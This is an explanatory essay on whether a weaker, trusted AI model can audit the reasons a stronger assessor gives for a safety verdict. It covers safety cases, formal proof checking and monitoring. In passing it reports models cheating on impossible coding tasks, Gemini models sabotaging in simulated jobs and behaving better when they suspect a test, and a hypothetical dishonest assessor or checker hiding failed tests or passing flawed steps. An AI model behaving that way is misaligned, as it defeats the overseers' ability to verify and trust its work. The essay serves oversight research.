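# Using a weaker, trusted AI model to check a stronger model's reasons for a safety verdict

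## What the scheme is and why it is proposed

Before an AI developer deploys a new system, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough. A strong AI model can make that judgement by studying the new system, giving a verdict and writing out its reasons. The reasons may run to thousands of pages, or depend on technical points that few people can follow. One proposal is to have a weaker model, which people already have grounds to trust, audit the reasons in place of a human reader.

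The scheme involves three AI systems. The *target system* is the one being assessed for safety. The *assessor* is a strong system that examines the target and gives a *verdict* (safe enough for a stated use, or not) and its *reasons*, meaning the claims, the evidence and the steps between them. The *checker* is a weaker model that receives the reasons, and in better versions of the scheme also the test logs and data behind them, and lists which claims it accepts and which it rejects. People then look at the verdict and the checker's findings and decide. A checker that sees only the assessor's prose can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow, but not a test result that the assessor made up.

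The checker is weaker than the assessor, but it may still read faster than any person and have more knowledge of statistics than most. It is a *trusted model* if people have grounds to believe that it isn't working against them, and in particular that it isn't *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Low capability is one of those grounds, because less capable models are less likely to scheme, according to *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

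Suppose a company wants to deploy a new model internally, to write code and run experiments. The assessor examines the model and produces a report of 2,000 claims, ending in the verdict that the company may go ahead. The company's safety team has time to examine 100 of them. If it picks them at random and exactly one of the 2,000 is wrong, it has a 5% chance of examining that claim. With 20 wrong claims, there is still a 36% chance that the sample contains none of them. The report would need to contain 58 wrong claims for the team to have a 95% chance of examining at least one, and the team might still not recognise that the claim was wrong.

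### Safety cases and deference arguments

The assessor's report is a kind of *safety case*. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, meaning that the probability is below an agreed threshold, such as 0.1% over the period of deployment. Safety cases come from other industries. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and aviation, car makers and others adopted them later.

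A safety case is usually structured as a tree. The top is the claim to establish, for instance that deploying the model inside the company will not lead to a catastrophe. Narrower claims support it, such as that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) will stay on the company's servers, and test results and other evidence form the bottom. When a claim needs all of its sub-claims to hold, Clymer and colleagues multiply the sub-claims' probabilities. Twenty sub-claims that each hold with 99% probability, given the ones before, support the claim above them with only about 82% probability. So one bad claim among 2,000 may be harmless or may invalidate the verdict, depending on its position in the tree.

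*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the standard UK defence definition of a safety case, which requires "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe". The scheme makes "comprehensible" hard to satisfy, because nobody on the safety team can take in the 2,000-claim report as a whole. At best, a model can follow it for them.

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds, in the order they expect developers to need them as AI grows more powerful. In an inability argument, developers show that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, they show that it couldn't do so given the restrictions and monitoring around it. In a trustworthiness argument, they accept that it could but give reasons to think it won't. In a *deference argument*, they rely on credible AI advisors that assert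 the system is safe.

Such advisors must be able to judge the safety of AI systems at least as reliably as human decision-makers can. They must also be trustworthy, meaning that they consistently deliver judgements of that quality when they are capable of it. Regulators already rely on human experts in much the same way. Clymer and colleagues expect ability to be easier to establish than trustworthiness, since developers can watch the advisors at work.

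Clymer and colleagues offer two ways to argue that an AI advisor is trustworthy. Researchers might read the advisor's "beliefs" from its internal workings and compare them with what it asserts, though in 2024 nobody had definitively located such beliefs in a model. Developers might instead consult several advisors, argue that they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way unless they are faking good behaviour, and then rule out faking. This second argument holds only if the new questions resemble those used to test the advisors. But deferring to advisors is most useful when the new questions are different. Clymer and colleagues give the example of asking an advisor whether thousands of pages of machine-learning research show that a system is safe. They suggest progressing in small steps, with weaker trusted systems helping to build stronger ones.

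### Why checking the reasons differs from trusting the advisor

A deference argument accepts the verdict because the assessor gave it, whereas a check relies on the assessor's reasons. In the ideal case, the assessor's character doesn't matter to a check, much as a mathematician can accept a correct proof from a known liar. But the reasons must then be sufficient on their own, and the assessor has to write them all down in steps that a less able reader can test. An honest advisor with sound intuitions that it can't articulate would satisfy a deference argument but fail the check.

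Safety reports aren't proofs, though. Some of the 2,000 claims will be arithmetic, but others will be more like "these forty tests cover the ways the model could do serious harm". A reader who accepts a claim like that is partly deferring to the assessor instead of checking the claim.

People who accept the checker's findings also defer to the checker, but instead of trusting it to judge whether the target system is safe, they trust it to judge whether a given claim follows from given evidence, 2,000 times over. Redwood Research calls this kind of arrangement partial deference, where people trust AI systems on some tasks and keep control of others, and expects it to matter well before anyone hands over everything. The checker must then meet milder versions of the two demands that Clymer and colleagues make of an advisor. It must spot a bad step at least as reliably as a human reader would,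 and it must report what it finds. People can test for this by writing small arguments with known flaws, whereas nobody has a stock of difficult safety verdicts with known answers on which to test an assessor.

The way models are trained is another reason not to take the assessor's verdict on trust. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that raters approve of. If the raters can't tell a good safety argument from a bad one, they reward whatever sounds good to them, and a stronger model gets better at producing it. A checker can be persuaded by the same arguments, but developers can at least measure how often this happens by testing it on arguments they know to be bad.

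### The case for replacing the human reader, and the losses

Safety cases had become too long to review thoroughly even before AI was involved. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar et al., 2025) cites air traffic control, where a safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers first have to find the argument in this material, and the effort can lead to superficial reviews that focus on presentation and barely examine the argument. Reviewers also tend to know less about the system than its developers do.

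The body of evidence about AI systems is even larger. In the summer of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated how a swarm of AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read them. Even if the transcripts averaged one million tokens each, one person would need about thirty working years to read them all once.

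The safety team will also have little time. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) concludes from this that each faster generation leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps build the next one. A team that needs six months to check 2,000 claims may finish after the company has moved on to another model.

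A model can also apply the same instructions to claim 1,900 as to claim 1, which tired people often fail to do. Developers can test it repeatedly by planting errors in hundreds of reports and running the checker on all of them. They then count the share of flawed justifications it rejects (its *detection rate*) and the share of sound ones it rejects (its *false alarm rate*). A human team could manage a few such rounds at most, and its members would start to remember the planted errors.

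Yu and colleagues had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases, from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The models found and described some real defects, but they also made things up, and some of their reviews were too generic to be useful. Yu and colleagues therefore rate them as effective assistants that cannot yet replace human reviewers. All four are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what those models could do. It may still be relevant to this scheme, which deliberately uses a checker that is not the best model available. Generic reviews are a particular risk because a team in a hurry would readily accept one that was fluent.

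Removing the human reader also removes someone who can be held responsible. Unlike a model, an engineer who signs off a safety case can face questions about it later and lose their job over it. A named person still has to take responsibility for the decision to deploy, and in the example that person's team has read 100 of the 2,000 claims.

The company loses outside judgement as well. A checker works through the claims in front of it, whereas a good human reviewer may ask why the report has no claim about, for example, what happens when many copies of the model work together. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. They also object that AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests at the point of deployment. Aircraft are safe to fly because of the decisions engineers made throughout development, and test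 flights without crashes are only one part of the argument. A checker could correctly pass 2,000 claims about test results without addressing that objection.

Human outsiders are imperfect checkers too. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report on Anthropic's pace of development, and groups like METR get access only as company policy allows. A checker model running on the company's own machines could read evidence that the company won't publish, but outsiders would have to trust the company's account of how it ran the check.

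Two models can also make *correlated errors*, which are mistakes they tend to make on the same cases. People make different mistakes from AI systems, so a human reader has a fair chance of catching what an assessor missed. A checker with training data similar to the assessor's may miss it too, so its agreement is weaker evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) offers a mathematical model of how components shared by an auditor and the system it audits can make both fail together. The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet estimate how often each shared component does this, so a company can use the mathematical model to choose between arrangements but not to determine how much sharing is too much.

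A company can also keep its human readers and let the checker choose what they read. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tests this on a simpler task. GPT-5.4 judges whether a model's response fulfilled or refused a harmful request, and its confidence determines which responses go to a person. The aim is for no more than a fixed share of the responses a person would call unsafe to escape review. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 7,040 requests and responses with human labels, the error rates were close to the target. In the example, the checker would pick the safety team's 100 claims, which is better than picking at random if its suspicions are accurate enough. The guarantee, however, assumes that the human judgement is correct. If no one on the team can follow a claim, they can't provide that judgement, and the company has only the checker to rely on.

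### Three conditions for the check to mean anything

METR's investigators faced the underlying problem in the Hugging Face case. Hall and Thompson describe a doubt that stayed with them to the end about whether their AI was telling them the truth about the AI they were studying. A passed check counts as evidence only if the checker can follow the assessor's reasons, those reasons are the ones that actually led to the verdict, and people have independent grounds, not supplied by the assessor, for believing the checker is honest.

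Suppose the assessor supports a claim with a statistical method it devised for that assessment. A checker that can't follow the method may still accept the claim because the passage reads like competent statistics. The checker's output doesn't show whether it understood the method. This risk grows with the *capability gap*, which is how much better the assessor is than the checker at the kind of work under review.

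An assessor's real reasons are the ones that produced its verdict. They matter because the assessor chooses which evidence to include. An assessor that had decided in advance to pass the target system could describe 300 tests accurately and leave out the five that went badly. The checker would find no errors in the 2,000 claims, but the verdict would still be worthless. The checker can judge a proof, or a claim it can confirm from raw data, without knowing the assessor's real reasons.

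The company's grounds for trusting the checker's honesty have to come from somewhere other than the assessor, such as tests that people designed and ran themselves, records of how the checker was made, or evidence that such a weak model could not keep up a deception. If the company asks the assessor which model would make a reliable checker, lets it write the checker's training data, or relies on its analysis to conclude that the checker isn't scheming, a dishonest assessor could arrange to pass the check. Its recommendation would sound just like an honest assessor's, so the company would learn nothing from it.

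## Sorting the reasons into those a weaker model can check and those it cannot

Suppose one of the 2,000 claims in the assessor's report reads: "In 400 test runs the model never tried to leave its sandbox, so it is unlikely to try when engineers use it." (A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment.) Before accepting this claim, the checker has to confirm that the logs of the 400 runs show no connection to a machine outside the permitted list. It also has to confirm that the model never tried a less direct method, such as persuading an engineer to run a command for it. Finally, it has to decide whether the 400 runs are enough like the company's real work to predict how the model will behave there.

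A short program can search the logs, and its answer doesn't depend on how clever the assessor is. Looking for attempts at persuasion requires a reader, but one of modest ability is enough. People reading the same transcript would mostly agree on whether it contains such attempts, and the company can plant some and count how many the checker finds. The only known way to test whether the runs resemble real work is to deploy the model and wait.

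### How to sort

Sorting starts with splitting each claim into steps that each have one conclusion, the evidence for it and the rule that leads from the evidence to the conclusion. Words like "so" and "representative" often mark sentences that combine a measurement with an interpretation.

For each step, the person sorting asks whether someone could write, before seeing the evidence, a procedure that returns yes or no without interpretation. If so, a program checks the step, for example by rerunning code, recomputing a statistic or verifying a formal proof. The program must read data that neither the assessor nor the target system could have altered.

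If there is no such procedure, the step goes to the checker only if informed people agree about cases of this sort and the company can build test cases with known answers. The company can then measure the checker's detection rate on such cases. Any remaining step is an *open step*. The checker can comment on an open step, but nobody knows how reliable its comments are.

| Step in the report | What settles it | What people still have to trust |
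| --- | --- | --- |
| The model solved 212 of 300 tasks | A program that rescores the saved outputs | The scoring rule, and that the outputs are genuine |
| The agent software blocks every call outside the permitted list | A proof checker | The list, and the fit between the proof and the real software |
| Transcript 88 contains no attempt to mislead the engineer | The checker | Its detection rate on planted attempts |
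| The experiment in appendix C supports the sentence that cites it | The checker | Its detection rate on planted false citations |
| These forty tests cover the ways the model could do serious harm | Open | Somebody's judgement |
| Taken together, the evidence puts the risk below 0.1% | Open | Somebody's judgement |

### Formal proofs and what they leave to trust

A weak checker does best against a strong author when the reasons are a formal proof, in which every line must follow from earlier lines by a rule on a fixed list. Finding the lines may take years, but checking one only means comparing it with the rule. The checker doesn't need to know why the author chose the line, so a capability gap that would ruin a check of prose does little harm. In Lean, a programming language that mathematicians use to write formal proofs, a small program called the kernel does this checking. Lecture notes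 from MIT (2026) point out that the search for a proof can be arbitrarily complex and unreliable, since people need to trust only the kernel.

People still have to trust the parts that must all work correctly for the kernel's acceptance of a proof to be reliable. These parts are called the *trusted base*. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as proofs by someone trying to deceive the user. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", it recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel, an independently written checker or both, and confirms that it proves the statement in the file. Even then, the user has to trust Lean's logic, the tool, the sandbox and the statement itself, and that no bug affects all the checkers at once.

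AI-assisted work exposed faults in several of these parts in the summer of 2026. In July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in the kernel. The developers say they pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report (quoted by forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). The bug worked even against comparator, according to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026. The independent checker nanoda didn't share it but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. In September the developers closed three more ways to prove a falsehood. An OpenAI researcher had found all three using the company's internal models, and nanoda also accepted one of the three false proofs, according to Lean's release note of 14 September 2026.

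The fault can also lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor marking a nonsense proof as correct because of a fault in a function that cuts up strings of text. A user who lists the proof's axioms can see that it relies on Lean's compiler, a far larger program than the kernel.

The three September bugs all needed a deliberately constructed input, so an honest assessor would be very unlikely to trigger one by accident. A dishonest assessor could search for one, and a more capable assessor would be better at finding it, so the assessor's ability matters a little even here. Running several independent checkers helps because disagreements between them can expose bugs that no single checker would catch, as Lean (2026) notes in a talk that lists four kernels.

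For a safety report, the larger risk is that the assessor proves the wrong theorem. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that PocketFlow, a small piece of software that carries out an AI agent's actions, enforces a stated policy whatever actions the agent chooses. Nobody needs to trust the AI, but people do need to trust the policy, the relations that tie the abstract model to the software, the verifier and compiler, and a small piece of connecting code. They also need to trust that every effect on the outside world passes through the interface in the proof. The paper excludes truthfulness and non-deception because those depend on what the AI's words mean.

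In the example, the assessor could prove that the target can't send its weights off the company's servers *through the agent software*. An engineer has to inspect the company's network to find out whether the target could send them another way.

### Choosing what to measure

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that safety assessments depend on steps that no mechanical check, such as a proof checker, can settle. They consider a plan in which AI agents research whether their successors are safe, resulting in an overall estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

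They call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on the right answer and can verify it, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, few people could define a bus precisely, but anyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. A *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* is one where human judgement is systematically wrong. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, so a panel of them would presumably have passed a paper that assumed it.

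One such task is deciding what to measure. Researchers can't test a model by giving it the chance to do catastrophic harm, so they measure a stand-in, such as its score on honesty tests, and judge how much that reveals about its behaviour in deployment. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a drug on patients gives direct feedback but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but the result may not hold for patients. A company that trains a model to make money can move gradually towards direct feedback, because its failures mostly cost money. For a model that might do irreversible harm, there may be no test that is both safe and informative.

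This also removes the usual remedy for bad judgement. Physicists abandoned the aether because later experiments contradicted it, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before any experiment corrects the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than those in human research, partly because training on reviewers' approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. One example they give is an agent that names a test file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

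They offer little direct evidence of how common such errors are. One figure they cite for current models is that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks. People noticed that cheating, and a statistic like this can't include errors that nobody noticed. They suggest measuring the problem with research questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, or with completed projects too recent to be in the model's training data. A company could use the same material to find out which open steps its checker judges better than chance.

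Splitting a fuzzy task into smaller ones helps when each part is easier to judge than the whole, which isn't always the case. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant an experiment on one specially built test model is to whether the new model is scheming. The question is small, but experts may still disagree about it, and a wrong answer could invalidate every conclusion that cites the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues regard it as an open question how far splitting makes safety research easier to judge. Some arguments also contain a flaw that nobody can find even after splitting.

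### Linked evidence

The other task Bowkis and colleagues single out is combining the evidence. They imagine ten papers that each suggest the new model isn't scheming and all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Even if every paper is correct up to its stated uncertainty, a reader who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

Some made-up numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that the target is scheming, and each paper halves those odds. Ten independent papers would lower the probability to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, that the papers are worthless if it is, and that their results don't indicate whether it is. The probability of scheming is then about 5% (10% of 50% plus 90% of 0.1%), roughly fifty times the first estimate. A checker that examined each paper separately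 would have found nothing wrong with any of them.

Errors in different papers can be linked by shared methods, by reviewers with the same biases, or by AI authors with the same training data. The assessor and the checker may share errors too. Some links are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others involve a whole group of papers even though no two of them look connected. Links can also appear suddenly, since if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, all the papers that assumed it couldn't will fail together.

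Bowkis and colleagues mention *Bayesian belief networks* as a partial aid. These are diagrams in which each claim is a node with a table of probabilities, and arrows show which claims depend on which. A program can do the arithmetic once somebody has decided where the arrows go. That decision is still an open-ended judgment, though a smaller one than deciding what all the claims add up to. Having an agent pick out the few papers that matter most would simplify the diagram, but it would require trusting the agent's choice.

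A weaker model can help by listing the assumptions, datasets and tools that each of the 2,000 claims cites and, for each one, counting the claims that would fail if it were flawed. If 140 claims rely on the same automatic classifier to label transcripts, the safety team should know that before reading them. The model is much less likely to notice an assumption that the report never states.

### When a benchmark decides

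Some safety work avoids these problems because a measurement settles whether it succeeded. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, contrasts its set-up with the one Bowkis and colleagues worry about. In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. Public benchmarks already exist for all ten.

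Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up and train the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as a half. It combined these fractions using a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them entirely. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

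Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system then froze the paper so that the agent couldn't change it to fit the result. One monitoring model checked the agent's code for banned shortcuts, and another rejected the method if the code did anything materially different from what the paper described. The second model's task is similar to comparing an assessor's reasons with the evidence behind them, as a checker does. But the score didn't depend on whether anyone found the paper convincing.

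The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours, and selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. Most of these were reruns of the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and none became a reported result.

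So a strong system can do useful safety work without anyone judging its reasoning, provided that people have already decided what counts as success. Deciding this was itself a fuzzy task. Chen and colleagues had to choose the benchmarks, and they inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand for each. They acknowledge that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a deployed model would behave and that the results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research.

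The check on general abilities shows how easy it is to miss an open step when the evidence is a number. All ten winning methods passed, but their scores on a test of following instructions all fell, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check passed them because, with 200 test questions, it could only catch drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. If the methods had no effect on instruction-following, ten falls out of ten would be about as likely as ten heads in a row, or 1 in 1,024 (this treats the cases as independent, though some share a target model). A program can confirm that every method passed the check, but this doesn't establish that the methods preserve general abilities, and the ten results taken together are evidence that they don't.

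### Who does the sorting

Splitting and sorting 2,000 claims by hand takes a lot of work. An obvious shortcut would be to ask a model which ones a program could settle. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, October 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 832 criteria from sources that include the EU AI Act, guidance from the US financial regulator FINRA and the rules of a working credit agent. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) had to decide whether a fixed procedure could settle each criterion or whether it needed judgement. For example, if a rule says that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement.

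Pairs of models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, scoring 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On the regulatory texts they scored 0.20 to 0.50. Rhodes also could not identify one cautious model to rely on. GPT-4o wrongly called only 1% of the judgement criteria in the regulatory texts checkable, the lowest rate of the four models, but it did so for 71% of those in the credit agent's rules, the highest rate. Wrongly calling a criterion checkable is the more dangerous error, because the criterion then goes to a program and never reaches anyone who might notice the mistake.

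Rhodes then kept only the criteria that all four models on the panel called checkable. On artificial examples with known answers, 99.2% of these criteria were in fact checkable. On the regulatory texts, 97.0% were, but the panel selected only 33 criteria and missed about four-fifths of the checkable ones. On the credit agent's rules, the share fell to 83%, with 7 of 41 wrong, because the models made the same mistakes. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on the regulatory texts, but when the instructions turned a split vote into a unanimous one, the panel was right only 58% of the time.

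Rhodes also tried writing the program that each criterion implied and accepting it if its results matched a reference model's. This failed because the programs that matched best were no more likely than the others to belong to checkable criteria. He attributes this to the reference model sharing the panel's blind spots.

His alternative is to test the program in four ways. The program must do more than hand the whole question back to a model, and it must read only data that the agent can't write. Its answer must change when the relevant data change and stay the same when someone rewords the record. One rule forbids the credit agent to mark a customer's consent as logged unless the customer explicitly consented. A program could look up that field, but the agent fills it in, so the program would only be repeating the agent's account of its own conduct. The four tests rejected five of the seven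 criteria that the panel had got wrong on the credit agent's rules. They also admitted far fewer criteria overall, and a program can pass all four while checking only part of what its criterion requires.

The exact rates probably won't apply to safety reports. The credit agent had only 73 rules, another model supplied the reference answers for the regulatory texts, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 are much weaker than the models of late 2026. The test for who can write the data still applies, so "The activity log shows no unusual access" belongs with the program steps only if the target system couldn't edit the log.

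### The sorted report

Suppose the company sorts the 2,000 claims by having a panel of models make nominations and a person confirm them, and treats every doubtful case as open. If 1,500 claims go to programs and 450 to the checker, 50 remain open. The safety team can now have two people independently examine every open claim, instead of picking its 100 claims at random.

That is a much better use of the team's time, but it may not be enough. If the verdict needs all 50 open steps to be right, and each has an independent 2% chance of containing an undetected error, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. To lower that to 5%, the team would have to reduce the chance of an undetected error in each step to about 0.1%, and nobody can measure an error rate that low on questions without known answers.

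The errors probably aren't independent. If the same misconception causes several of them, they will tend to occur together, which makes a report with no errors more likely than 36%. In the extreme case, there is a 98% chance that all 50 steps are right and a 2% chance that all 50 are wrong. The average number of errors is still one, but a single mistaken assumption makes every open step wrong, including any that the company was counting on as a backup for another.

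Reducing the number of open steps helps more than rereading them. With ten steps instead of 50, the same 2% chance of error in each gives an 18% chance of at least one error. The company can often remove an open step by changing the deployment instead of the argument. If the report depends on the claim that the target wouldn't misuse internet access, the company can cut off that access. A program can then test the network block, and an engineer can look for other ways out.

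## Choosing a checker and establishing that it can be trusted

In the sorted report, 450 steps go to the checker, and the company has to choose a model for the job. It could use one of its own older models, a small model derived from the assessor, or an open model from another developer that it can run on its own machines. The company needs reason to believe that the model is honest and won't simply repeat the assessor's mistakes.

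Evidence of honesty can come from five places, and a dishonest assessor could interfere with each of them.

| Ground for trust | What it shows at best | How the assessor could spoil it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The checker lacks the abilities that scheming needs | It couldn't keep up a deception | By designing or scoring the ability tests |
| It behaves honestly on cases with known answers | It reports what it finds in cases like those | By writing the cases |
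| Auditors can find hidden aims in altered copies of it | They would probably notice a similar aim in the original | By doing the auditors' analysis |
| People have a record of its training | The assessor had no hand in it | By writing some of the training data |
| Researchers have examined its internal workings | They found no trace of the problems they looked for | By interpreting the results |

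### Is the checker incapable of scheming?

Inability to scheme is an attractive basis for trusting a checker because nobody has to find out what its aims are. To scheme, a model needs *situational awareness* (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test) and *stealth* (the ability to act without its overseers noticing). A model that lacks both may still have bad aims, but ordinary tests should expose them.

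Clymer and colleagues describe how to argue that a system lacks an ability. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists ways the system could cause harm and designs simpler tasks that any system capable of that harm could do. Developers then train the system on those tasks and show that it still fails. Failure after training is much better evidence than failure without it, because a model that hasn't been trained on the tasks may have abilities that the testers' prompts didn't bring out. A good task for a checker would be telling real reports from ones with planted flaws. The company could train a copy of the checker on this task and see whether it ever beats chance.

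Google DeepMind made an argument of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It claimed that a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, who spent about four person-months examining the argument from outside the company, praise its clarity but dispute the claim about stealth in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both accidents happened without covert skill, through access to an important system and a failure of ordinary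 controls.

A checker needs even less stealth to sabotage an audit, because it only has to accept one flawed step, which would look exactly like an honest mistake. But it needs situational awareness, because a checker that also accepted flawed steps in tests would have a poor detection rate and be rejected. A company that relies on the checker being incapable of sabotage should therefore concentrate on whether it can tell a real audit from a test.

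Barrett and colleagues also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind's claim covered only the model or also its tools, long-term memory and surrounding software. They point out that an argument based on missing abilities stops holding over time, because developers deliberately improve some of those abilities. This is less of a problem for a checker, since the company can freeze the checker's weights, but the company would need to test it again after adding new tools or a memory.

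The best models of late 2026 are probably no longer incapable of scheming. In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, had only an exploratory approach to misalignment, with no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, makes stealth and situational awareness a level of ability that the company tracks. The company can still go ahead with a model that reaches this level if safeguards make the risk acceptable, or if it judges the model very unlikely to have the necessary tendencies. The argument is then that the model wouldn't scheme, rather than that it couldn't. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the definition of the level "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

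*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests that put Gemini models in simulated jobs where they could commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in around 2–3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor running the scenario was set to red-team them. Scheming-related reasoning was notably more common in Gemini 3 than in Gemini 2.5. The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and typically behaved more safely when they did. Because the scenarios were designed to bring out sabotage, these percentages don't estimate how often a checker would sabotage an audit.

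Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, had a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Apollo saw no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. A company that wants to rely on incapability may therefore have to use a model no more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even for that model the argument is disputed.

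### The case for the weakest model that can do the job

In a February 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues for relying on less capable systems where possible. He is discussing handing nearly all safety research and strategy to AI, a much bigger step than an audit. He would hand that work to systems only slightly above the minimum ability it requires, and he puts that minimum at roughly the level of top human experts.

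Greenblatt's main reason for preferring less capable systems is that more capable ones are more likely to scheme. Less capable systems are also easier to supervise on any given task, which makes it easier to train them to pursue what people want. If one does turn out to be scheming, people have a better chance of recovering. Greenblatt mostly dismisses the objection that smarter systems would work faster, because an expert-level system might already run more than 30 times as fast as a person, and the slow part would be the months people spend making the handover safe.

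This suggests that the company should choose the weakest model that can handle the 450 steps. Deciding whether an experiment supports the sentence that cites it takes far less ability than running a research programme, so the minimum may be well below expert level. The company could also train the model in particular skills, such as statistics, instead of using a more capable one. Greenblatt recommends something similar for safety research. He is especially wary of general ability at *opaque reasoning*, reasoning that people can't read.

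Greenblatt doesn't specify how weak a model must be to be trusted. He gives no measurement of how fast the chance of scheming falls as ability falls, and he expects the trade-off to be hard to estimate even when the time comes to decide. For most of the essay, he also assumes that scheming has been dealt with separately. His argument is therefore a reason to prefer weaker models in general, but not evidence that a particular one is honest. A weaker checker can also follow fewer of the assessor's reasons.

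### Tests, audits, records and internals

Planted flaws test a checker's honesty as well as its skill. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways good results can mislead. One is *distribution shift*, where the real cases differ from the test cases. For example, planted errors may be simpler than those a strong assessor makes. The other is a *black swan*, a rare input that triggers very bad behaviour and that no test happened to include.

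The checker might also recognise that it is being tested. A checker is easier to test than most models in this respect, because a report with a planted flaw can otherwise be identical to a real one. If the company mixes such reports into the checker's normal workload, little besides the flaw itself can reveal the test. People should plant the flaws, because an assessor that planted them could pick the kinds that the checker is good at finding.

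In an auditing exercise, one team trains a copy of the checker to have a hidden aim, such as accepting any claim that favours deployment. A second team, which doesn't know the aim, tries to discover it. If auditors usually succeed, their failure to find anything wrong with the real checker is some evidence that it has no hidden aim. Clymer and colleagues rank *testbeds*, artificial systems that researchers build to study a problem, among the most promising bases for a safety argument. But an aim trained in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose over a long training run. Greenblatt thinks scheming would probably not be too hard to solve if researchers had testbeds that closely matched real cases, but that condition is hard to meet.

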